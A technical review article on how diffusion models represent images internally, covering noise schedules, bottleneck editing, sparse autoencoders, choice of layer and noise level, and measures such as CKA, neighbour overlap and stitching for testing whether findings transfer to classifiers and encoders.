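# Using What Is Known About Diffusion Models' Internal Representations to Explain and Safeguard Other Vision Networks

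## What a diffusion model represents and what transfer would mean

A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise from images. Starting from pure noise and repeating this step many times produces a new image, and this method now dominates image generation. Researchers have found structure inside these networks that a person can read and edit. For example, shifting a list of the network's internal numbers in a particular direction adds a smile to a face. Some other vision networks make decisions that people want explained, such as a classifier that scores a lung scan for cancer risk. Whether knowledge about diffusion models helps with these other networks is an open question. The source model is the diffusion model that researchers have studied, and the target model is the other network to which they want to apply what they learned.

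### How noise goes in and comes out

Most later work builds on the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out. It has two halves. The forward process involves no learning at all: it takes a clean image and adds a little Gaussian noise (an independent random number for every pixel value) at each of 1,000 steps. Nobody has to walk through the steps one at a time, because a single formula gives the noised image at any step t:

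xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean image, ε is a noise image of the same size, and ᾱₜ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. Under the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, the variance of the noise added at each step rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. So at step 250, the image has a weight of 0.72 and the noise has a weight of 0.69. By step 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and at step 1,000 the image's weight is under 0.01.

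The network learns the reverse process. Training picks an image and a step at random, mixes in noise by the formula, and gives the network the result and the step number. The network estimates the noise ε, and training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the true noise. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and subtracts a fraction of the estimated noise 1,000 times, adding a little new random noise along the way. Because of this added noise, the same starting noise can lead to very different images.

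Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, took the randomness out. Their sampler, DDIM for short, runs on an already trained network. At each step the noise estimate ε̂ goes into the formula above, which one solves for the clean image to get a guess x̂₀. The next, slightly cleaner image is then

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂

With no random term left, the starting noise alone determines the final image. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) treats this as a key advantage of the method. The steps can also run backwards, turning a real photograph into the noise from which the model would regenerate it. This process, called DDIM inversion, is only approximate, because each backward step uses the noise estimate from the neighbouring step. Song and colleagues measured the reconstruction error on CIFAR-10, a set of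 tiny photographs. The mean squared error per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.014 with 10 steps to 0.0001 with 500. Editing one thing in a real photograph while leaving the rest unchanged depends on this error being small.

The denoising network can be a U-Net or a transformer. Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and expands it again, while skip connections carry fine detail across. Its narrowest point is called the bottleneck. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. A separate autoencoder first compresses a 256 × 256 colour image to a 32 × 32 × 4 grid of numbers, and the noise is added to that grid. The diffusion transformer cuts the noisy grid into patches (256 if each is 2 × 2) and passes them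 as a sequence through up to 28 layers of equal width, so it has no bottleneck to examine.

Diffusion models have moved to transformers faster than research on their internal representations has. *Generative Models* (2026) counts diffusion transformers among the dominant families and notes that nearly all large image and video generators work in a compressed space. *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability* (Lakhani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 81 studies published up to March 2025, and the vast majority of the models studied were U-Nets. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) still describes the transformers' internal representations as much less understood. A finding about "diffusion models" is therefore often a finding about U-Nets, which many current generators no longer use.

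### Three places where "the representation" may be

Lakhani and colleagues rightly complain that authors use "latent space" for several different things. They distinguish the noisy images, compressed versions of those images, and the activations inside the U-Net. A slightly different division is more useful for studying transfer, because one further kind of representation comes from a component that ordinary diffusion models lack.

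The noised latent is the noise-like image that the forward process or DDIM inversion produces. It is the same size as the model's input, which is 49,152 numbers for a 128 × 128 colour image. After inversion it holds enough information to rebuild the picture, but there is some disagreement about how much meaning it holds in usable form. Song and colleagues blended the starting noises of two generated images and got what they considered meaningful in-between pictures. In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) tried the same with real photographs of two faces, which is closer to what an editor of real images needs. The in-between images kept the overall composition and background colours but resembled neither person. Their explanation is that the noised latent stays tied to raw pixel values, because x₀ enters the formula above directly, pixel by pixel.

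Internal activations are the values that the denoiser's layers compute while it processes a noised image. They depend on both the layer and the noise level, so a claim about them needs to specify both. The same photograph yields one set of activations at step 50 and another at step 500. Lakhani and colleagues report that the U-Net's bottleneck often carries the most meaning. The survey *Diffusion Models and Representation Learning* (2024) describes how Chen and colleagues took a diffusion model apart in stages to find out where its useful features come from. They credited the denoising rather than the diffusion process. If they are right, the useful features depend little on the long chain of steps that sets diffusion models apart from other networks, which is mildly encouraging for transfer.

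The semantic code comes from the diffusion autoencoder, which Preechakul and colleagues built because they found the noised latent unsatisfactory. They trained an encoder jointly with the denoiser to summarise the clean image in 512 numbers, which the denoiser receives as extra input at every step. A very noisy image has lost most of its content, so the code lowers the training error most when it supplies that content. To check what the code and the noise each control, the researchers held the code fixed and redrew the noise. Details of the hair, skin, eyes and mouth changed but the person stayed the same, whereas a different code produced a different person. Reconstructions from the code and random noise scored 0.073 on LPIPS, a perceptual distance on which 0 means identical, compared with 0.011 when the inverted noise replaced the random noise.

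The semantic code is the tidiest of these representations, but it is also the only one that researchers have to add deliberately. Some of what they learn from it is therefore about an encoder designed to be readable.

### The targets, and two tools for reading them

The simplest target is an image classifier, which takes a picture and outputs a score for each possible label. Two general-purpose encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, are also common targets. CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts to place a picture and its matching text close together. It can classify images into categories it was not trained on by comparing each picture with the category names. In *DINOv2* (2023), Oquab, Darcet and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on images alone and distilled it into smaller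 ones, aiming for features that other people could use without further training. The two encoders represent different information. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) found that a DINOv2 model that turns each image into 768 numbers was strong on distinctions between categories but weak on the attributes that people mention in captions.

A linear probe tests whether a network's activations carry some property. The researcher freezes the network, collects its activations for labelled images, and trains a linear classifier on them, which can only compute a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold. If the probe does well, the property is present in a form that is easy to read off, but this does not show that the network uses it.

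A probe finds only what the researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of features, often thousands of them, without labels. It is a small network that approximates an activation vector a as a sum, a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the d's are dictionary entries and nearly all of the f's are zero for any one image. It is trained to reconstruct the vector accurately from few entries. A person then looks at the images on which an entry is most active and tries to name what they have in common. If this succeeds, the entry is called a concept, meaning a direction or dictionary feature that responds to something nameable. The naming is a human judgement, and some entries are hard to name.

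### The DeMeTeR hypothesis

The hope of transfer is explicit in DeMeTeR, "Interpreting Diffusion Models Through Representations", a research project in Warsaw. Its hypothesis is that understanding diffusion representations "can improve the safety and explainability of other deep learning models", according to the official summary, the National Science Centre's *DeMeTeR*. The summary lists Przemysław Biecek as principal investigator. The project runs from 2024 to 2028 with funding from the Polish National Science Centre (grant 2023/50/O/ST6/00301), according to the research group's page *Research grants*.

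The project aims to improve the practical and theoretical understanding of diffusion models' latent and internal representations, and to develop new ways of manipulating those representations that make deep learning models safer and easier to explain. The researchers ask how the representations can improve the understanding of current image diffusion models, what limits the generative process, and how to overcome these limits. They also ask how to apply this understanding to the safety of large diffusion-based models, and how to use the representations to explain networks that make predictions from images. The University of Warsaw's *Computer Science* (2024) call for a doctoral student contains the same list.

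The hypothesis is broader than the questions because it includes the safety of classifiers and encoders, which no question addresses. The question about explanation concerns other networks, but the one about safety concerns diffusion models themselves. A typical case is concept erasure, which changes a generative model so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. "Understanding" could also mean three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

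### Three claims that need different evidence

One claim is that the finding itself also holds in the target network. In a small example, Preechakul and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read 40 face attributes, such as smiling, from the semantic code. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.925, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same test gave 0.891 on the codes of StyleGAN, an image generator that produces a picture in a single pass, without denoising. Face attributes are therefore linearly readable in both networks. The gap between the scores is weak evidence of a difference, because StyleGAN's codes for real photographs come from an error-prone search. The test also doesn't show that the two networks arrange the attributes in the same way, and StyleGAN, as another generator, is an easier target than a classifier would be. The claim would fail for a given target if probes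 there did no better than guessing, or no better than probes on the same network with random weights.

A separate claim is that the method ports to the target, regardless of what it finds there. Linear probing works on a diffusion autoencoder's code, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports linear-probe results for CLIP too. The method would still have ported even if the two sets of results disagreed about every property. The claim would be weakened if the method broke on the target, needed a redesign to run there, or lost to a simple technique that the target's users already had. DeMeTeR's hypothesis also needs methods that move from diffusion research to other networks, and both linear probing and Latent Integrated Gradients moved the other way. Researchers probed classifiers before they probed diffusion models. Latent Integrated Gradients, which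 marks the pixels that influenced a classifier, was first used with a single-pass generator, and *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) later rebuilt it on a diffusion autoencoder.

The remaining claim is that a diffusion model can serve as a tool for testing another network, which doesn't require the two networks to resemble each other. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to replace nodules in lung scans with healthy-looking tissue, or to insert new ones, and recorded how the risk score from a separate network, Sybil, changed. They needed only Sybil's inputs and outputs. They acknowledge that the score may change because of traces left by the diffusion model rather than because of the nodule. If the score changed just as much when the diffusion model redrew a patch that was already healthy, the test would be measuring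 the effect of the redrawing, not of the nodule.

The hypothesis is probably easiest to support for instruments, but that support is also the easiest to overstate. The Sybil audit relies on a diffusion model's ability to fill in a masked region, not on anything researchers have learned about its activations or codes. The audit is evidence that diffusion models are useful, but DeMeTeR proposes more than that. Sobieski and Biecek come closer to the proposal with their counterfactual explanations, which are small realistic edits that change a classifier's prediction. Their method relies partly on knowledge about the representation, since they search for edits in the semantic code because earlier work had found that directions there correspond to visible attributes.

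## Reading findings out of a diffusion model

A diffusion model computes activations in every layer at every noise level, so a researcher who wants a finding to transfer must first choose which layer and noise level to examine. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, point out that these models spread meaning across layers, timesteps and even attention heads. The researcher then picks a way of reading the activations, and tests the reading by changing them and checking whether the image changes as predicted. The first well-known attempt used a single layer, the bottleneck of the U-Net, which researchers still use.

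### The bottleneck as an editable space

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, wanted to edit photographs with an already trained diffusion model, without changing its weights or adding an encoder. Changing the starting noise distorted the picture, and shifting the noise estimate ε̂ at every step did almost nothing. The DDIM sampler subtracts ε̂ to get its guess at the clean image, x̂₀, and then adds ε̂ back to reach the next noise level, so the shift nearly cancels out. On the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues, about 99.5% of it cancels at step 500.

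Their remedy was to edit only one of the two uses. They add a change Δh to the bottleneck activations h, take x̂₀ from the edited network, and keep the original estimate for the noise term:

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · x̂₀(h + Δh) + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂(h)

The network therefore runs twice at each step, once with the edit and once without.

To find the Δh for a smile, Kwon and colleagues used CLIP to embed two descriptions, "face" and "smiling face", along with the unedited and edited versions of x̂₀. They trained Δh so that the change from the unedited to the edited image pointed in the same direction in CLIP's space as the change from the first description to the second. A penalty on pixel differences helped preserve the rest of the photograph. A small network with two convolutional layers learned to output Δh for any h and any timestep. Training this network took 1,000 images and about 20 minutes on three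 graphics cards.

The edit applies only to the early part of generation. For a smile, it runs from step 1,000 down to about step 513, when x̂₀ already shows nearly all the visible attributes of the finished picture. Ordinary denoising then continues to step 167, and the last steps add a little random noise to improve fine detail. Bigger changes need a longer edit. Turning a photograph into a self-portrait by Frida Kahlo, for example, required editing until step 321.

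One direction works for many images, so this is a finding about the representation as well as a way to edit images. A Δh that made one face smile also made other faces smile. Doubling it strengthened the smile, reversing it removed the smile, and adding the Δh for "young" to it changed both attributes at once. For ordinary face attributes, a single average direction, used for all images and all steps of the edit, gave nearly the same results. However, the edits rarely changed the overall style or the objects in the background. In a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the space did not divide neatly by category. For example, a single orange, a pile of oranges and a cut orange each had a different representation. The directions also became less similar towards the end of generation.

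*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) later obtained very similar edits in the same space without the asymmetric formula, by adjusting the size of the direction. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still builds on both the bottleneck and the formula. A bigger concern for transfer is that CLIP supplied the meaning of "smiling". If someone later finds the same direction in CLIP, part of the agreement will come from having used CLIP to define it.

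### Ways of reading the activations

Researchers can test an edit direction causally by applying it, but they have to name the attribute beforehand. A linear probe also needs labels, but it can run on any network that has activations. A high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the property, as *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) notes. A low score may mean that the property is missing or that reading it takes a more complex function, as Loos (2025) explains in *An analysis of representation similarities in latent diffusion models*.

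Attention maps are the easiest option in text-to-image models because they require no extra training. Cross-attention layers connect each region of the image to the words of the prompt, and the strengths of these connections form a rough map of where each word applies. However, these maps are poor candidates for transfer because an ordinary image classifier has no prompt to connect image regions to.

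Sparse autoencoders need no labels and also work on classifiers, but they are harder to apply to diffusion models, which run over many timesteps. According to *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), some researchers train a separate dictionary for every timestep, some reuse a dictionary from one timestep, and others share a single dictionary that takes the timestep as an input. Separate dictionaries can fit each noise level closely, but their entries are not directly comparable, so the researcher has to match them across levels. A shared dictionary makes it easier to follow a concept over time. *SharedSAE* (2026) used one across the attention blocks of a U-Net and all timesteps, and found that concept activity moves from the early downsampling blocks towards later blocks as denoising proceeds. A researcher who watches only one layer may therefore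 miss a concept that is still active elsewhere. *CASL* (2026) uses a simpler method and trains its dictionary on the bottleneck at one fixed timestep.

### Which layer

Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024), in *Revelio*, made one of the more systematic comparisons of layers. They trained a separate k-sparse autoencoder for each layer. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used text-to-image U-Net, each autoencoder kept the k = 32 largest of its 81,920 features for each image and set the rest to zero. They then looked at the images that activated each feature most. On photographs of pets, features from the bottleneck grouped animals by their position in the frame, features from the second upsampling block (up_ft1) grouped them by breed, and features from the next block mostly responded to textures such as grass.

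To measure this, Kim and colleagues took the ten images that most activated each feature, computed the standard deviation of their class numbers, and averaged the results over 1,000 features. A lower score means purer features. The measure is crude because class numbers are arbitrary, so breeds 3 and 4 count as more alike than breeds 3 and 30. Scores for the pets ranged from 8.59 in up_ft1 to 9.90 in the block before it, while ten random images from 37 equally common breeds would score between 10 and 11. The average feature was therefore only a little purer than chance, although the best examples are striking.

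Their second check carries more weight. They trained a classifier, Diff-C, on the same activations, with the breed labels that the autoencoder never received. It has four convolutional layers and 40 million parameters, which is light next to a diffusion model but far more powerful than a linear probe. Its accuracy shows how much someone can recover from a layer, not how plainly the information lies there. Some of its results on the pets, in per cent:

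| Model and layer | Timestep 25 | Timestep 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, bottleneck | 69.97 | 68.03 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, up_ft1 | 88.61 | 86.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, bottleneck | 56.80 | 56.15 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, up_ft1 | 84.74 | 81.77 |
| Diffusion transformer, block 10 | 87.49 | 80.89 |
| Diffusion transformer, block 14 | 88.61 | 83.02 |

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the bottleneck scored nearly 19 points lower than up_ft1. But on Caltech-101, where the task is to tell apart categories as different as elephants and sailing ships, the two layers scored about the same, at 87.59% and 87.72%. Coarse shape, which the bottleneck retains, is probably enough for that task.

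The reading method also matters. Loos averaged each block's activations over the whole image and trained linear probes on the averages, for five versions of Stable Diffusion. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the best block in Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the bottleneck at 57%, ahead of up_ft1 at 51%. In version 2.1, the bottleneck reached only 45%, behind an earlier block at 50%. No single layer is best for all diffusion models, or even for all versions of Stable Diffusion.

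In *Not All Diffusion Model Activations Have Been Evaluated as Discriminative Features*, Meng, Xu and colleagues (2024) offer a reason why up_ft1 often does well. A denoiser takes in noise and must output noise, so activations near its input and output are noisy. They found that this noise fades through the downsampling half, is almost absent in the first half of the upsampling part, and then returns. They also looked inside the attention layers, which earlier comparisons had mostly ignored. The queries and keys in these layers, which determine how strongly regions influence one another, could also serve as features. In self-attention layers, however, they often reflect only how close regions are in the image. For example, a patch on a horse's neck resembled the background next to it more than the rest of the neck.

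Transformers have no bottleneck, and it is less clear which of their layers is best. Kim and colleagues found the purest features in block 14 of 28, and *Diff-Feat* (2025) also got its best results from intermediate layers, across several architectures. But *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) chose the 27th of 28 layers in the same kind of transformer, after testing how well clusters of activations matched ImageNet categories. The two criteria measure different things, so each choice may suit its purpose.

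The transformer's block 14 matched the best U-Net layer on breeds, but the two networks arrange information differently. Kim and colleagues saw no transformer features that grouped photographs by composition. When they coloured each image region by the main directions of variation in its features, the U-Net's maps showed distinct objects, while the transformer's colours ran together. They suggest this is because convolutions build in a stronger spatial bias. The difference could also come from training data, since the transformer learned from ImageNet and Stable Diffusion's U-Net learned from captioned web images.

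A controlled experiment points to a more specific difference, the long skip connections of a U-Net. In *Why DiT Models Underperform as Representation Learners without Long Skip Connections*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two diffusion transformers that differed only in whether they had these connections. They used the activations, with no further training, to match points between pictures, such as the left ears of two cats. The transformer with skip connections matched 41.10% of points correctly, and the one without matched 34.68%. Better image generation doesn't fully explain the gap, because a version with skip connections still reached 38.85% when they stopped its training early, at about the plain model's image quality.

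The researchers argue that the middle layers build up a representation of the clean image, but the output also depends on the noise. Without skip connections, the noise has to pass through those same layers and contaminates them. When they fine-tuned the whole network on the matching task, the scores were nearly equal (64.70% without skip connections, 65.69% with them). This suggests that the plain transformer has most of the information but in a form that is harder to read, so a simple probe would be misleading.

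### Which noise level

Low noise levels usually work best for fine distinctions. In *Revelio*, the pet features were purest at timestep 25 of 1,000, with a score of 8.59 (lower is purer), and worsened to 9.53 by timestep 500. The images that most activated a feature at timestep 500 tended to share a texture or dim lighting rather than a breed. *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026) trained linear probes on images of plankton and found that their performance also peaked around timestep 25 and dropped sharply at higher noise. Noise destroys small details first, including the markings that separate two breeds or species.

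Noise does less harm when categories are coarser, and it can even help. On Caltech-101, the bottleneck features were purest at timestep 200, with a score of 8.17 (lower is purer), compared with 9.35 at timestep 25 and 16.65 at timestep 500. Kim and colleagues guess that some noise makes the features more general, but they did not test this.

Whether adding diffusion features to CLIP's helped also depended on the noise level. Kim and colleagues fed activations from up_ft1, together with CLIP's, into LLaVA, which joins an image encoder to a language model to answer questions about pictures. A language model graded the answers. LLaVA scored 56.6 with CLIP alone and 59.9 with activations from timestep 25 added, but only 56.8 with activations from timestep 200. Adding DINOv2 instead lowered the score to 47.0.

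The gain came from conversation and detailed description. On complex reasoning, the combination at timestep 25 scored slightly below CLIP alone (67.9 against 68.4), while the one at timestep 200 scored 70.5. On a second benchmark the improvement was 1.1 points. These results are modest evidence that diffusion activations carry visual detail that CLIP lacks. If anything, they suggest that the two networks represent images differently, because features that merely repeated CLIP's would have added little.

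The same timestep number can mean different amounts of noise in different models. Some video models mix image and noise linearly, so at 60% noise the image has a weight of 0.4. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the image has a weight of 0.16 at step 600 of 1,000. Some papers count in the opposite direction, with 0 for pure noise. Reporting the image and noise weights is safer than reporting the step number.

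### What interventions can change, and when

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) both read and intervene on the internal representations of Stable Diffusion 1.4 as it goes from pure noise (t = 1) to the finished image (t = 0). They trained separate sparse autoencoders, each with 5,120 features, on three blocks at three moments in this process. To name the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and used other vision models to outline the objects. They gave a feature an object's name if the region where the feature was active overlapped the object's outline well enough.

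They then tried to predict where each object in a prompt would end up. For every location in the image, they compared the names of the most active features with the object's noun, which gave a predicted outline. They scored it by dividing the area shared by the predicted and actual outlines by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match would score 1. Using bottleneck activations from the first pass through the network, before the sampler had updated the image, the average score was about 0.26. That is enough to locate an object roughly but not to give its shape. It is still surprising, because the model's own estimate of the clean image shows nothing recognisable at that point. The predictions improved until the middle of the process and then levelled off.

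To test whether the features control the layout, Tinaz and colleagues tried to force an object into a chosen quarter of the picture. They added the object's features to the bottleneck activations in that quarter and subtracted them everywhere else. Across ten objects, such as a dog, a book and a banana, the object landed in the right quarter 80% of the time when they intervened early in the process, 35% in the middle and 23% at the end. Chance would give 25%. One middle-stage edit was meant to move a large book to the top left, but it turned a teacup that was already there into a book. The comparison between stages isn't entirely even, because the early edits were ten times as strong as the middle ones. They found that weaker early edits did not work consistently.

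Style followed a different pattern, with edits working best in the middle of generation. Each style edit added a single feature, for example one for cartoons, at every location, and counted as successful if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the concept. 69% of early edits, 93% of middle edits and 78% of late edits succeeded. This is a weak test, because any increase counts and a random change would pass about half the time. The size of the increase is more informative. CLIP similarity rose by an average of 0.021 for middle edits, but only 0.006 or 0.007 for early and late ones. Early edits mostly rearranged the picture without giving it the style, and late edits changed only fine texture.

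Results from late in generation show why a reading needs an intervention to back it up. At the end of generation, the features predict the layout better than at the start, but changing them no longer affects it. The partly denoised image probably fixes the layout by then, and the U-Net's skip connections carry it past the edited block. Tinaz and colleagues name this leakage as a limitation and expect transformers, which usually lack such connections, to avoid it. However, if Meng and colleagues are right, skip connections also make activations easier to read, so models without them may be harder to read.

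### Which slice to compare with a classifier

A finding from a diffusion model therefore applies to a particular layer and noise level, which together make up a slice of the model. A classifier has layers but no noise level, so anyone who claims that a finding holds in both networks has to say which slice of the diffusion model they compared with the classifier.

How well a diffusion model seems to represent a concept can depend on the layer and timestep tested. A researcher checking whether Stable Diffusion 2.1 separates breeds of dog and cat as a classifier does might test only the bottleneck, because it is known as the semantic layer. At timestep 200, Diff-C gets 56% of the breeds right there, which could wrongly suggest that the model represents breeds poorly. The same model reaches 85% in up_ft1 at timestep 25.

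A poor choice of block or noise level can erase the signal. Loos used Stable Diffusion to match points between pictures and got about half of them right with the best block at low noise. At very high noise, most blocks fell to around 5.5%, the score for always guessing the same position in the second picture.

The choice of depth and noise level may also have misled researchers about video models, which earlier studies described as good at geometry and weak at meaning. In *Gen4U*, King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Veo3 and the open model Wan 2.2 across depths and noise levels. At each combination, they measured how closely a video's ten nearest neighbours matched its neighbours in DINOv2, in a video encoder and in a language model that received only the captions. Agreement peaked at 60% noise in both models, but at different depths. It was highest about a quarter of the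 way through Wan 2.2, while Veo3 had two separate peaks with a dip between them. Sampling only the middle of Veo3 would therefore have underestimated the agreement. The newer models are also more capable than the ones in the earlier studies, so the choice of depth and noise level can't explain the whole difference from the earlier findings.

King and colleagues also show that the best noise level and depth depend on the probe. When they classified the action in a video, a linear probe on Veo3 did best at about 60% noise and 70% depth. A probe with an attention layer, which can pick out particular regions, did best at about 30% noise and 80% depth. They think the detail at lower noise is scattered across the frame, so averaging blurs it. The attention probe also did poorly at 90% noise, which suggests that the problem at such levels is missing information, not a weak probe.

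Comparing a 28-layer transformer at ten noise levels with a 12-layer classifier gives 3,360 pairs, and the best of so many will look good partly by luck. King and colleagues report the pair of layers with the highest agreement, as is usual for this measure. A fairer test would choose the pair on one set of images and report its agreement on another, and run the same search on a network with random weights. The random noise also adds some variation, so *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trains a separate probe for every layer and noise level and averages over three draws of noise.

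The bottleneck directions are harder to relate to a classifier because the steps best suited to editing and those best suited to reading features lie near opposite ends of the diffusion process. Kwon and colleagues add a smile between steps 1,000 and 513, when the picture is mostly noise, whereas the features that best identify a pet's breed come from step 25. A classifier normally receives clean images, so its natural counterpart is the diffusion model at low-noise steps, and a direction from the noisy half has no obvious equivalent in the classifier. The diffusion autoencoder's semantic code is convenient for explaining classifiers because it has no noise level and so avoids this problem.

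## Measuring whether two networks represent images alike

After choosing a layer and noise level of the diffusion model, a researcher runs the same images through the diffusion model and the target network and compares their activations. Comparing them number by number doesn't work, because the layers may have different widths, and even two copies of one architecture put their features in different places if they start from different random weights. Centred kernel alignment and neighbour overlap instead compare how each network arranges the images relative to one another. Stitching trains a simple map from one network's activations to the other's.

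### Centred kernel alignment

Suppose that n images go through both networks. Put the activations of one network in a table X, with a row for each image and a column for each activation, and those of the other network in a table Y. Then subtract each column's mean. The linear form of centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator is large when activations in one network rise and fall together with activations in the other, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Rotating either set of activations, or multiplying all of them by the same number, leaves the score unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others does change it.

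Because of the squaring, CKA depends mostly on the few directions along which the images vary most. For example, if two networks have 100 independent directions each but share only one, and that one has 30 times the variance of each of the others, their CKA is 900/999, or 0.90.

Real networks show a milder version of this. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared DINOv2 with language models that received only captions of the same images. CKA between them was 83–92% of its level between two vision models, but a measure that ranks all the distances between images reached only 51–58% of its level between vision models. Three directions accounted for 80% of the CKA score. A high CKA is therefore good evidence that two networks share a coarse layout of the images, but not that a particular concept will transfer, because the concept may lie along a direction too small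 to affect the score.

CKA can also be high by chance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the expected score when the images are paired at random:

expected CKA = √(P_X · P_Y) / (n − 1)

Here P is the effective number of directions along which a network's activations vary. For 1,000 images and 768 activations that vary equally and independently, P is about 434, so two unrelated networks would score about 0.43. With 10,000 images they would score 0.07. Activations in real networks are correlated, which lowers both P and the chance score, but the chance score still differs between layers and between models. With a debiased version of CKA, unrelated networks have an expected score of zero.

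### Neighbour overlap

Neighbour overlap depends only on which images are closest to each other. For every image i, one finds its k nearest neighbours in each network, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and calculates the share they have in common:

overlap = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Two unrelated networks agree on k/(n − 1) of the neighbours on average. With 1,000 images and k = 10, that is 10/999, or about 1%. A score of 0.15 is fifteen times as high, far more than chance could explain, but it also means that the two networks share, on average, only 1.5 of an image's ten neighbours. A paper that reports only "fifteen times chance" omits this low overlap, which matters most to someone who wants to apply a finding from one network to the other.

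Any change that preserves the order of the distances leaves the overlap unchanged. Shi and colleagues point out that a perfect CKA score would guarantee perfect overlap, because all distances would then agree up to a common scale. The reverse isn't true. In practice, however, scores are far from perfect, and a high CKA can occur with a low overlap. In the example with one shared direction, the networks would disagree about most neighbours despite a CKA of 0.90, because the 99 unrelated directions make up about three quarters of the squared distance between two images.

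A high overlap shows that the two networks treat the same images as similar. If a diffusion model groups photographs of spaniels, the target probably groups them too. But the measure produces no map between the networks, so it can't be used to find which direction in the target corresponds to a smile.

### Stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use the other's activations. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, send an image through the lower layers of a network B, then through a small connecting layer s, and then through the upper layers of a network A. Both networks stay frozen, and only s learns, by training on A's task. The stitching penalty is the extra error that remains after this training:

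penalty = min over s of L(A_upper ∘ s ∘ B_lower) − L(A)

L is the error on the task, and ∘ means that the output of the part on the right goes into the part on the left. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that someone could replace A's lower layers with B's and lose no more than 3 points of accuracy. The difference between a CKA of 0.8 and 0.9 is much harder to interpret.

The connecting layer has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. For convolutional networks, Bansal and colleagues used a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in the image. As a check, they stitched in a network with random weights, which gave a high penalty, especially at later layers. When they also retrained the upper layers, the test could fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

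Replacing a network's lower layers with those of another that had the same architecture but different starting weights lowered accuracy by up to 3 points. When one network had learned from labels and the other without them, the drop was up to 5 points, while CKA for such pairs ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. One reason stitching and CKA disagree is that CKA compares all of a layer's activations. Adding 1,000 random activations to a layer would lower its CKA with other layers, but the connecting layer used in stitching can give them zero weight. Stitching can also work in one direction and fail in the other, for example when one network has learned more.

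A drawback is that the result depends on A's task. If A sorts dogs by breed, a low penalty shows that B's activations contain what breed recognition needs, but not whether they contain information about lighting or background. A low penalty also doesn't show that the two layers arrange images alike, because s can rotate and stretch the activations.

Stitching is useful for transfer because it produces an explicit map. If the map s is linear, it sends a direction d in the source to s(d) in the target, and one can then check whether s(d) has the same effect there. The effect may differ, because training fitted s only to the directions that A's task uses. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues also joined networks of similar architecture, which is easier than joining a denoiser to a classifier.

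### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of the two networks correspond, so they usually compare every pair and report the best score. This raises the score expected by chance. If a single unrelated pair has a 5% chance of exceeding some threshold, the best of 100 independent unrelated pairs has a 99.4% chance.

Searching many pairs of layers for the highest score inflates neighbour overlap only slightly. With 1,000 images and k = 10, the score of an unrelated pair varies by only about 0.001 around its average of 0.01, so the best of 3,360 such pairs would score only about 0.014 by chance. The real figure would be lower still, because adjacent layers have similar activations. The search inflates CKA more, because some layers have a much higher chance level than others and the search tends to pick them.

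Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both problems with a permutation test. They shuffle the inputs of one network so that its activations no longer belong to the same items as the other's, using the same shuffle for every layer. Then they repeat the entire search and keep the best score. After many shuffles, roughly the 95th percentile of these scores becomes the threshold τ, and an observed score S turns into

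calibrated score = (S − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if S is below τ. A neighbour overlap of 0.15 with a threshold of 0.015 would become 0.137, hardly a change. A CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45 would fall to 0.09.

This test is easy to pass, because the shuffled networks have no relationship at all. Two untrained networks would probably pass it too, since images with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in both. Showing that two networks have learned the same thing also requires a comparison with a network that has random weights, as in the stitching experiments.

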